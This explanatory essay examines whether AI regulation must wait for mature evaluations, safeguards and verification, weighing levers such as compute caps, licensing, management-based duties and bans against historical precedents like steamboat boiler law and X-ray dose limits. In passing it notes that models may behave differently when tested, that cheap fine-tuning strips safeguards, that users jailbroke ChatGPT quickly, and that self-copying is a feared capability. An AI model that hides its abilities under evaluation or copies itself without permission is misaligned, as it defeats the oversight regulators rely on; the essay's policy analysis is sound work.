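# Governing AI risk without mature technical tools: which levers can bind now

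## Why regulation is said to need technical tools first, and the reply

AI regulation consists of the laws and official policies that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act, one of the first comprehensive AI laws, in 2024. In the United States, a 2023 executive order told federal agencies to develop AI governance standards, but the next administration rescinded it in January 2025. In June 2026, *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reported that state legislators had introduced some 370 AI-related measures that year.

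Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights using very large amounts of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers don't program a model's abilities directly, so even they learn about them partly by experiment. This is why three kinds of technical tool matter. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a technical measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour or misuse, such as training a model to refuse to help with weapons. Verification means that someone other than the regulated party checks whether it is following a rule.

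The dependence claim is the view that AI regulation cannot work until reliable evaluations, safeguards and verification methods exist. Its opponents argue that governments already have levers, meaning legal or policy instruments that change what AI developers may do or what it costs them. They hold that several of these levers can work before the technical tools are ready.

### The claim, premise by premise

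To regulate a dangerous technology, lawmakers have to decide what counts as dangerous, what the regulated party must do about it, and how officials will check compliance. For AI, these tasks seem to call for evaluations, safeguards and verification, respectively, all of which are immature. A law that passes now will therefore be either empty, because it demands "appropriate" levels of safety that nobody can specify, or arbitrary, because it sets a numerical threshold with no known relation to danger.

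Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, criticized the Act as empty while the EU was still drafting it. Under EU product law, the statute sets essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies then write technical standards that specify which tests to run, which metrics to use, and how to build the product. A company that follows these standards is presumed to meet the statute, and one that doesn't typically has to prove that its method protects consumers at least as well. The draft Act called for "suitable" risk management and "appropriate" metrics and left the rest to technical standards that did not yet exist. Pouget doubted that anyone could write them, because engineers did not know how to make neural networks, the systems behind most recent advances, reliably respect safety and fundamental rights, or how to test whether a given network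 did. Users had got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, despite its developer's testing. The standards bodies could not resort to vague standards either, since EU law expects technical standards to be "objectively verifiable".

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research, and found rules that "depend on technological solutions that are not yet feasible". For example, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but no evaluation existed for a wide range of risks, and researchers were unsure how far to trust those that did exist. The Act also presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer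 must then notify the European Commission. The gap Reuel and colleagues found in reporting duties of this kind was in enforcement. Developers could comply, but the authorities had no method for verifying whether anyone was training a large model in the first place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives a fuller list of the missing tools, including reliable evaluations, verification of computing workloads and of model properties, and verifiable audits.

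*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, is the widest survey of the difficulty. It examines, for each of four popular proposals, whether consensus technical solutions exist to implement it and whether government has the capacity to run it.

- Disclosure rules can demand information that nobody is able to produce, such as a forecast of a system's impacts or an account of why a large model gave a particular answer.
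- Registration needs a criterion for which models must register, and researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. A model that falls below the line at release can also cross it later, when users train it further or connect it to other software.
- Licensing inherits that problem. In addition the regulator must set a pass mark in advance for a model with no particular task, and must decide which updates call for a new licence. A companion brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, puts the time to set up the agency and the criteria at months, if not years.
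- Auditing lacks uniform criteria, an agency with the staff to do it, and a profession of independent auditors.

Some of the evidence in that article concerns failures of ordinary administration more than missing science, and better evaluations would not have prevented them. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first declined to classify its facial scanning as AI.

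A more radical version of the claim is that deep learning lacks the kind of theory that makes safety tests reliable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that crash tests work because a causal theory links the test to the road. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a collision at 50 km/h will also protect them at any lower speed, where the deceleration and hence the force are smaller. Drug trials rely on theory in a similar way when researchers choose patients by weight because they have reason to think that weight governs the effect of a dose. In the paper's example of testing without such a theory, a regulator gives a talking toy a handful of requests, some dangerous and some innocent. If every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", the toy can score perfectly by refusing any request with that word, and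 then give instructions for a bomb to a child who phrases the question differently. A larger test has the same weakness, because nobody knows which features of the requests the model is using.

The argument shows that test results are not guarantees, but it is less persuasive as a case that they carry no information. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that regulators approve drugs whose side effects nobody fully understands.

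The most recent statement on verification comes from Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count fissile material, but a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that runs weather forecasts, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a rented cluster. Guha and colleagues attribute trillions of parameters to GPT-4, a 2023 model, so Koonin's example does not show that the largest training runs are equally easy to hide.

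These writers supply premises for the claim that regulation needs technical tools first, but they mostly don't draw that conclusion. Reuel and colleagues want more research and more technical staff in government. Guha and colleagues caution against rushing into heavy regulation but recommend a duty to report incidents. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval wherever AI makes high-risk decisions. Koonin rejects approval before release, but he would make frontier developers document their models' capabilities, test findings and incidents, and open those records to a government body. He disputes that any of this restrains developers in other countries.

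### Evaluations and safeguards in 2026

Writing from 2026 suggests that technical tools are still immature, though it contains little direct measurement. Koonin thinks that requiring formal safety tests before release is "unlikely to be effective", given the breadth of the risks, the many uses of each model and the speed of change. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reports that there are no widely adopted technical standards or certification regimes, and that strong defences are lacking for models that adapt while in use. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) says that verifying an untrusted supplier's claims about a model or its training data, without direct access to either, is still an open problem, although researchers are exploring several methods. Both papers draw on older work for these points. Marino and Lane take the term "open problem" from a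 2024 paper by Reuel's group, and the remark about certification has a 2020 citation. The two papers are therefore better evidence of what researchers believe than of how current tests perform.

Governments do use evaluations. The UK's AI Safety Institute has built tests for skills in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, and a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at establishing that a model lacks one. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives several reasons: abilities may surface only in use, further training can strip a model's safeguards for as little as 200 dollars, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave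 accordingly. Evaluations therefore give regulators better grounds for stopping a model than for approving it.

### The reply

Defenders of early regulation can accept all of this and still deny that every AI law needs the three tools. Lawmakers often control a danger without measuring it directly, by attaching the rule to an actor, an input, a harm or a date. They have done this with hazards that science could not yet quantify.

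The levers in dispute differ mainly in what they apply to. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. A compute cap forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it develops or releases certain models, and that permission can depend on who the company is and how it works. Information powers let officials demand documents, reports and answers. Export controls block the sale of chips above a stated performance to stated destinations. A ban on a use outlaws an application, such as facial recognition by the police, regardless of how good the model is. A waiting period makes a developer wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build the next one. A pause halts training or release until a set date or until an exit condition is met, meaning a stated event or finding that ends the restriction.

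The underlying disagreement is about who should bear the burden of immature tools. Pouget saw three possible futures for the AI Act: the technical standards are lax, they are unhelpful or unfinished, or the EU keeps its requirements although complex systems cannot meet them. In the third, the developer has to persuade the authorities, and a developer who fails uses a simpler system until the science improves. The developer therefore bears the burden, whereas the dependence claim would delay regulation until the tools improve. The drawback is that useful and possibly harmless systems stay off the market. Koonin would add that these restrictions affect only companies within the law's reach.

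A proposal that starts from the weakness of testing can still depend on measurement. CFG argues that because testing is weak, states should intervene before anyone develops a dangerous system, by defining which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees in advance. Lawmakers can prohibit a class of systems without evaluations if they define the class by a visible feature. Safety guarantees would still require evaluations, because guaranteeing the safety of a model that does not yet exist takes more predictive knowledge than testing one that does.

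### Six points at which a law can need measurement

A law can need measurement at some of six points and not at others, so saying that a lever "needs" or "does not need" technical tools is too coarse. An ordinary speed limit is a useful test case, because nobody thinks it had to wait for a science of dangerous driving.

| Point | Question | Answer for a speed limit | What AI lacks, on the dependence claim |
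|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | How much is too much? | A number, such as 50 km/h | An evaluation that shows where danger begins |
| Coverage | Whom or what does the law reach? | Every vehicle on that stretch of road | An evaluation that picks out the dangerous models |
| Duty | What must they do, or not do? | Stay at or below the number | A safeguard that works |
| Detection of breaches | How do officials learn of a violation? | Radar, or a stopwatch and two marks on the road | Verification of what a developer is training or running |
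| Proof | What evidence will persuade a court or agency? | A reading from an accurate instrument | A test result that experts accept |
| Exit | What ends the restriction? | A sign at the end of the zone | A finding that the danger has passed |

Police must measure a driver's speed to detect and prove a violation of the speed limit, but nobody has to measure danger. A council may study accident records before it chooses 50 over 60, but the limit is just as binding if the council copied the number from the next town. The driver can comply using a pedal she already has, so no engineer needs to invent a safeguard first. In court she can dispute the radar's accuracy, but she can't defend herself by showing that she drove safely at 70. She might have that defense under a duty to drive with reasonable care, because a judge decides case by case what that duty requires.

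A speed limit would fail if the police could not observe speed from outside the car. The level, the coverage and the duty would all stand, but only honest drivers would slow down. A reporting duty tied to training compute was in roughly that position in 2024, if Reuel's group was right that authorities could not tell who was training a large model. A limit that applied "until the road is safe" would have a different problem, because someone would have to decide what safe means and gather evidence for it, a judgement that a fixed number avoids. A restriction can therefore be simple to impose but have no workable condition for lifting it.

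The speed limit is also a favorable example, because speed is a good proxy for risk: it is easy to observe, and a faster car hits harder. Training compute is a weaker proxy. Guha and colleagues point out that better algorithms can give small models some abilities that only frontier models had shown. A FLOP threshold would then be out of date, even though it would still be easy to state.

### Binding and well aimed

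A lever binds if it changes conduct, and it is well aimed if that conduct is dangerous. Guha's team separates two related questions, whether compliance with a rule is feasible and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. Much of the disagreement over early AI regulation comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

A rule can fail to bind even when there is no technical obstacle to enforcing it. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and late reporting can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample that the law review article cites, almost 55 per cent of trials were in violation. Anyone can check whether results are in the database, but officials had shied away from punishing violators.

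A rule can also fail in the opposite way, by changing conduct without addressing the danger. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold. The rule changed what the company made, but whether it served its purpose depended on what buyers could do with the slower chips. Guha's group raises the same doubt about limiting language models to defend against biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those in a widely reported study of chatbots, and suggested that checks on the laboratories that synthesise genetic material might do more. Their comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023 and may not hold for later models, but it shows how a strict, enforceable limit on models could leave a more important bottleneck untouched.

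Immature evaluations give more reason to doubt that a lever is well aimed than to doubt that it can bind companies. Officials can often see whether companies have changed what they do, but it is harder for them to learn whether the change made anyone safer if they don't know which models are dangerous and why. A badly aimed rule also harms people, including small developers and the outside researchers who find many of the flaws. This is one reason Guha's group puts incident reporting first among its recommendations. A reporting duty takes little technical capacity to run, and the reports give regulators evidence for aiming other rules.

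## Rules, standards and proxies when risk cannot be measured

Lawmakers who can't tell which AI projects are dangerous still have to choose between rules and standards. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what is required. With a standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable care", a court or agency decides later what the duty required in a particular case. (These standards are different from the technical standards that European bodies write for the AI Act.) Poor measurement causes problems for both forms, and the more flexible standard isn't always the better choice.

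### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards and who bears them. Rules are typically more expensive to create, because the lawmaker has to work out what to require before anyone acts. Standards are more expensive to use, because each person has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to investigate what that person did.

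The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often people will use the law. Suppose that a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 1 to write and 1 each time. After ten cases both have cost 11, and from then on the rule is cheaper. Millions of drivers use a speed limit every day, so the savings soon exceed the cost of carefully studying what the limit should be. By contrast, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, counted only a handful of companies that develop frontier AI systems, all of them rich enough to cope with some legal uncertainty. On frequency alone, a law for so few companies should be a standard.

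Uncertainty also seems to favor standards. If nobody yet knows how much care is enough, a lawmaker can't find out now, however much it spends, but a court hearing a case in five years may know. But Kaplow also identified a drawback of postponing the question. People are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, and a standard has no definite content until after they act. This matters little on the road, because drivers can guess what "reasonable" means from a century of shared experience. A developer about to train a model unlike any before it has much less experience to draw on.

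Waiting for a court also assumes that the court can remedy the harm. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from a legal research institute, makes the general point that preventive measures are worth more when harm is hard to reverse. It adds that these measures are more likely to be overbroad because they rest on predictions.

When risk cannot be measured, a good rule is hard to write and a standard is hard to follow. A bad rule is easy to write, because a legislature can pick a number in an afternoon without doing the research. Companies will know exactly what to do, but the rule will restrict harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

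### Proxies and their errors

The errors come from the proxy, the easily observed feature that a law uses in place of risk. Proxies for the risk of an AI project include the number of operations in a training run, the developer's spending and the speed of its chips. A law is over-inclusive if it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it misses harmful conduct, and many laws are both. A threshold on training operations, for example, might cover a huge model that forecasts the weather and miss a small one that designs viruses.

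Some proxies are reliable enough to replace direct measurement. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out that regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs instead of putting a detector on every chimney, because chemistry fixes the relation between the carbon in the fuel and the gas in the air. No comparable law connects the number of operations used to train a model with the danger it poses. Guha's group pointed out that better algorithms can weaken the connection, and LawAI notes that models well behind the frontier could become capable of serious harm. The primer also ranks chip controls among the bluntest available, since a shortage of chips holds back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development.

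Standards can produce these errors too. Kaplow distinguished whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how detailed that content is. A rule can be very detailed, with a threshold that varies with the training data, the number of users and the developer's safety record. A court can also apply a standard crudely, by judging what was "reasonable" only from the model's size. But extra detail reduces errors only if officials can observe the extra features. If one of those features is "able to help someone make a pathogen", officials again need evaluations to apply the rule.

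A published threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Often the law intends this, and a driver who slows from 60 to 49 in a 50 zone is safer. But it becomes a problem when someone can lower the proxy without lowering the risk. Multinational companies arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the letter of the law allows, and they can prove with audited books that they complied. A developer could likewise stop a training run one per cent short of a compute limit and make up the difference with better data. Such gaming weakens a proxy over time, because any correlation lawmakers saw between the proxy and the danger dates from before anyone had a reason to game it.

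Under a standard, if a company's own practice will help settle what counts as reasonable, the company has a reason to make safety look difficult and expensive, and it is usually the only one that knows the true cost.

### When a crude line beats a test

An invented example shows how these errors trade off. Twenty AI projects are under way, and 4 of them are dangerous. Covering a project imposes a burden of 1, in delay and paperwork, and prevents any harm the project would have done. Each dangerous project the law misses causes harm of H.

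In a simple example, 4 of 20 projects are dangerous. Each project that lawmakers cover adds 1 to the total loss, and each dangerous project they miss adds H. A bright line that covers 8 projects, 3 of them dangerous, misses one dangerous project, so the total loss is 8 + H. Lawmakers could instead test every project with a weak evaluation that catches half of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags a quarter of the safe ones. This covers 2 dangerous projects and 4 safe ones and misses 2 dangerous ones, so the total loss is 6 + 2H. The bright line covers two more projects but misses one fewer dangerous project, so it is the better choice whenever H exceeds 2.

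Now suppose the evaluation improves until it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the safe ones. On average it then covers 3.6 dangerous projects and 0.8 safe ones, and misses 0.4 dangerous ones. The total is 4.4 + 0.4H, which is less than 8 + H whatever the value of H. The table also includes covering nothing and covering everything, neither of which requires any measurement.

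| Policy | Projects covered | Dangerous projects missed | Total cost | If H = 5 | If H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover nothing | 0 | 4 | 4H | 20 | 200 |
| Weak test | 6 | 2 | 6 + 2H | 16 | 106 |
| Bright line | 8 | 1 | 8 + H | 13 | 58 |
| Good test | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 + 0.4H | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| Cover everything | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Until the good test exists, the cheapest policy is to cover nothing when H is below about 2.7, to draw the line when H is between 2.7 and 12, and to cover everything when H is above 12. Using the weak test is never cheapest. Once H exceeds 39, covering everything is cheaper than using even the good test. Two people who agree about the state of evaluations can therefore disagree about regulation, because one expects an ordinary product failure and the other expects a catastrophe.

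Poor measurement favours rules in this example, and better measurement removes their advantage. But the line is also a test, which catches three quarters of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 of the 16 safe ones. It does better than the weak test only because its proxy predicts danger better. A line that covered 8 projects at random would catch 1.6 dangerous ones on average and cost 8 + 2.4H, which is worse than the weak test at any value of H. Gaming can also remove the line's advantage. If one of the three dangerous projects above the line shrinks to just below it, the cost becomes 7 + 2H, and the weak test is again better.

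Lawmakers can't do this arithmetic with any confidence. To know that the threshold covers 3 of the 4 dangerous projects, they would have to know which projects are dangerous, and finding that out takes good evaluations. They have to guess from past incidents and expert opinion. The example also assumes that covering a project averts its harm. That is true of a ban as long as developers obey it, but a duty to install a safeguard averts harm only if the safeguard works.

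### Duties to plan and document

A legislature that trusts neither its proxies nor its tests can require companies to manage the risk themselves. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation. Each company must identify its own hazards, decide how to control them, write down the plan and check that it works. By contrast, technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods, and performance-based regulation prescribes results. Management-based regulation suits industries where regulators can't easily measure results and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one method to work for all of them. Frontier developers resemble one another more than food companies do, but their technology changes fast enough to meet the second condition.

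Meat inspection is one of their main cases. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point. Processors also had to monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. They didn't need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors could read the plans and records, and could find a company in violation if its plan was inadequate or it shipped contaminated food.

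Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show how such duties can discourage planning. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the company to take any action the exercise shows to be in the public interest, and there is also a 10 per cent chance that this will cost $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan.

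An AI developer would face the same incentive if it had to shelve any model in which its own evaluations found a dangerous ability. Lawmakers who want companies to act on their findings must therefore also require them to search, and need officials who can tell a serious search from a token one. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators will usually have to enforce both planning and implementation.

Planning alone sometimes helps. A Massachusetts law makes companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals draw up plans to use less, but doesn't oblige them to follow the plans. Even so, about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But cutting chemical use often saves a company money, which precautions against a rare catastrophe are less likely to do.

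Where the company's interests diverge from the public's, oversight depends heavily on the inspectors' competence. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to judge the new plans, although the department had staff in every plant. The department could at least compare the plans with results, because it also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in samples, but AI regulators have no equivalent measure. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can do some good but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

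American laws on frontier AI already rely on this method. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in late 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. Officials can check that a framework exists without running an evaluation, but judging its quality takes much the same expertise that the meat inspectors lacked.

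### From principles to rules

Schuett and his colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would have the law begin with high-level principles and make them more specific over time. One such principle is that developers must reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how developers did this, perhaps from inside the companies' offices. They might also require a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. As good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise, more of the principles would become specific rules. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report.

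Their main reason is that the risks are poorly understood and the safety practices are new. A rule that prescribes a particular practice today might entrench one that doesn't work, and would discourage developers from inventing a better one. But the proposal also assumes, more doubtfully, that officials will find it much easier to judge a company's practices than to specify them. The meat inspectors' experience counts against this. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators currently lack expertise and information, and they want governments to hire urgently and consult outside experts in the meantime. They also accept that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but are unsure which form of law this favours, because a company can abuse its discretion under a principle and can game the wording of a rule.

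History also doesn't show whether principles or rules should come first. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear power regulation moved in roughly the opposite direction, from concrete rules that the regulator's own experts wrote towards a more principle-based approach.

Their advice conflicts less than it seems to with the invented example, in which poor measurement favoured a bright line. The example was about which projects the law should cover, while Schuett's group is mostly concerned with what a developer must do to make a system safe. Ignorance about which training methods work is a strong objection to a law that prescribes one, but a weaker objection to a law that forbids training above a certain size, since a developer can comply without any special method. A statute can also combine the two forms by using a numerical threshold to decide which companies it covers and giving those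 companies an open-ended duty.

An open-ended duty is a poor choice when the potential harm is very large, because it lets the developer proceed while everyone is still learning what the duty means, and they might learn it from a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues mention limits on training compute as one option for people who reject their assumptions.

### Banning an outcome

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A one-sentence ban would define the offence by an outcome that nobody knows how to recognise in advance, however clear the rule sounds. A lawyer would object that officials could not apply it until it was too late. While a model is in training, its developer can claim, perhaps sincerely, that it will fall short of superintelligence, and no existing test could prove otherwise. By the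 time the system's abilities are beyond dispute, the ban has already failed. Meanwhile, the companies' own lawyers would look for what the ban still permitted.

Governments could instead ban attempts to build superintelligence. Defendants would be easy to identify, since several developers have announced superintelligence as their goal and Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs. But if the law relied on stated aims, a company could probably escape it by changing what it says.

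A more promising substitute is a ban on precursor capabilities, which fall short of superintelligence but might lead to it, such as an AI system's ability to do AI research unaided or copy itself to other computers. Such a ban could apply before the worst harm occurs. It would depend on evaluations, but only to reveal dangerous abilities, which is what they do best. As in Coglianese and Lazer's model, the developer would still have an incentive not to search thoroughly.

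Governments could also limit the size of training runs, or the number of advanced chips in a data centre, without evaluating any model. This would prevent superintelligence only if building it takes far more computing power than today's models use. In that case, controlling data centres would be rather like controlling uranium enrichment plants. If superintelligence instead depends on a better algorithm, a limit on size might not stop anyone. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are a worrying precedent. Within months of OpenAI announcing its first such model in 2024, university researchers were adding similar abilities to existing models for less than $5,000.

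Others reply that this discussion concedes too much to corporate lawyers, because regulators can enforce a law's purpose as well as its letter. Canada and the United Kingdom have general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities disregard certain schemes that satisfy the wording of tax law but defeat its purpose. Japan's tax authority has a reputation for going further and penalising companies that exploit its published guidance in bad faith. A sensible government would stop a laboratory from engineering airborne Ebola even if the laboratory's lawyers had found a gap in the biosafety rules.

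Enforcing a law according to its purpose works well against evasion. If a developer splits one large training run into two that each fall below the limit and then combines the results, an official who can consider the law's purpose can count them as one. This approach helps less with the problem of timing. A tax authority examines transactions that have already happened, and a company that loses can pay what it owes with interest. The Ebola case is easy because everyone knows what Ebola does, but with a new AI model, officials would need grounds for believing that the project threatened what the law was meant to protect. Such a law would also be harder for companies to predict, and some might move their riskiest work abroad. Enforcement by purpose is therefore more useful as a supplement to a bright line than as a replacement for one.

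The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 open letter launched by more than 200 public figures and scientists, asks governments to agree on international limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It leaves the drafting to them, but its organisers suggest examples, which vary in how much measurement they would need. Officials can recognise a programme of mass surveillance, or a decision to give an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, without testing any model. But they would have to test systems to enforce a ban on those that can copy themselves without human permission.

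## Hazards that were regulated before they could be measured

Governments and professional bodies have often set limits on a hazard before scientists could measure it or engineers could control it. They did so with steam boilers, X-rays, food additives, weapons and car exhaust. The results range from a sharp fall in deaths to a treaty that one of its sponsors secretly broke for well over a decade.

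### Steamboat boilers

In the 1830s, steamboat boilers on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers often exploded, and engineers disagreed about the cause. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes several theories of the time: hydrogen formed inside the boiler and ignited, cold water turned to steam instantly when it touched red-hot iron, or electricity set off the blast. Most experts blamed low water, which left part of the metal uncovered so that it overheated and weakened.

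After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that the Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But few people on the rivers read the Institute's report, and the argument about causes went on into the 1840s.

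In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and in July the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required steamboat owners to have an inspector judge every six months whether their boilers were "sound and fit for use", but gave the inspector no criteria for deciding. The owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, and Langlois and colleagues note that these fees were the inspectors' only pay under the Act. They add that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a careful one was almost useless without a pressure test.

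The 1838 Act also relied on the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour. If a boiler burst and injured someone, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise, so an injured passenger did not need to know why boilers burst. But few passengers sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. The new Act allowed a working pressure of at most 110 pounds per square inch in a new boiler 42 inches across, built of quarter-inch iron plate, and inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that one's. Once a year the inspectors, now paid by the government, filled each of these boilers with water and raised the pressure to 1.5 times the working limit. A weak boiler would fail fairly safely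 during the test, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. The Act also required pumps that kept the boiler full while the boat was stopped, and licences for engineers and pilots.

Langlois and colleagues estimated traffic on the western rivers, along with the rates of explosions and deaths. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
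|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 0.27 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 0.08 |
| 1844–47 | 43 | 342 | 0.08 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 0.02 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 0.04 |

Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect of the first Act, passed in 1838. Deaths did halve in the five years after the Act, but the *Moselle* alone accounts for almost a quarter of the deaths in the five years before it.

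They did find one for the 1852 Act. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate of explosions in 1853 would have been more than four times what it was. By 1860 it would have been about 1.7 times the actual rate, which suggests that much of the improvement might have come later without the Act. The statistics also can't separate the Act's effect from that of other changes around the same time. Better pumps and glass water gauges came into wide use around 1850, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised the Franklin Institute's findings.

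Bernhardt found that crews often ignored the pressure limit, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold the pressure to 170 pounds. The Treasury Department also had hundreds of boats fitted with a "safety guard", a device that relied on an alloy melting when the boiler got too hot. It apparently worked badly, and engineers resented it and had got rid of it by the early 1860s. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests.

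The 1852 Act is therefore a precedent for regulating a danger that has a reliable test but no settled theory. The pressure test was reliable because it put boilers under the same kind of stress that burst them in service, but more of it, and because iron behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. AI evaluations do not reproduce the stresses of real use, let alone exceed them, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

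### X-ray limits before the roentgen

Early X-ray workers burned their skin, and some lost fingers. One early safety rule prohibited testing the beam on their own hands. By the 1920s they wanted a numerical limit on exposure, but they had no agreed unit for it.

In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that in any 30 days an operator should receive no more than one hundredth of the erythema dose, the radiation dose that reddens skin. A history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists a similar proposal from the same year by Rolf Sievert, who suggested a tenth of the erythema dose in a year. Mutscheller's limit is about 12 hundredths in a year, so the two nearly agree. Radiologists adopted the roentgen as a unit three years later, in 1928, according to Taylor (1958), *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)*.

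Skin reddening was an imprecise measure of dose. The dose that reddened skin varied with the patient's age and complexion and with the type of rays, and doctors judged redness differently. Even so, the limit carried over when doses came to be measured in roentgens. Later estimates put the erythema dose at about 600 roentgens, so Mutscheller's limit was about 6 roentgens in 30 days, or 0.2 a day. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) gives 0.2 roentgens a day as the international limit of 1934. An American committee halved it in 1936, and the Manhattan Project used the lower figure to protect its workers.

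These were professional recommendations, which hospitals could ignore. They also rested on Mutscheller and Sievert's assumption that a dose too small to injure the skin did no harm. Skin reddens within weeks, but radiation can also cause cancers that appear decades later, and by the end of the 1950s the main protection bodies assumed instead that any dose carries some risk. The international recommendation for workers today is an average of 20 millisieverts a year, roughly a thirtieth of what Mutscheller would have allowed.

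Limits on AI could go wrong in the same way if regulators set them by the failures that are easiest to see, such as offensive or plainly false answers. The mistake about X-rays was easy to correct because the same radiation causes burns and cancers, so lowering the dose limit reduced both risks. But AI has no single quantity that drives all its harms, so a stricter limit on visible errors might do nothing about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

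### The Delaney clause

In 1958 nobody could say how much of a cancer-causing chemical was safe to eat. Congress avoided the question by setting the limit at zero. The Delaney clause of that year's Food Additives Amendment forbids the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Congress added a parallel clause for colourings in 1960. Scientists still had to test chemicals on animals to learn which ones caused cancer, but they no longer had to estimate the risk to people. The clause seemed uncontroversial at the time. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) quotes a Senate report which said the bill would mean the same without the clause.

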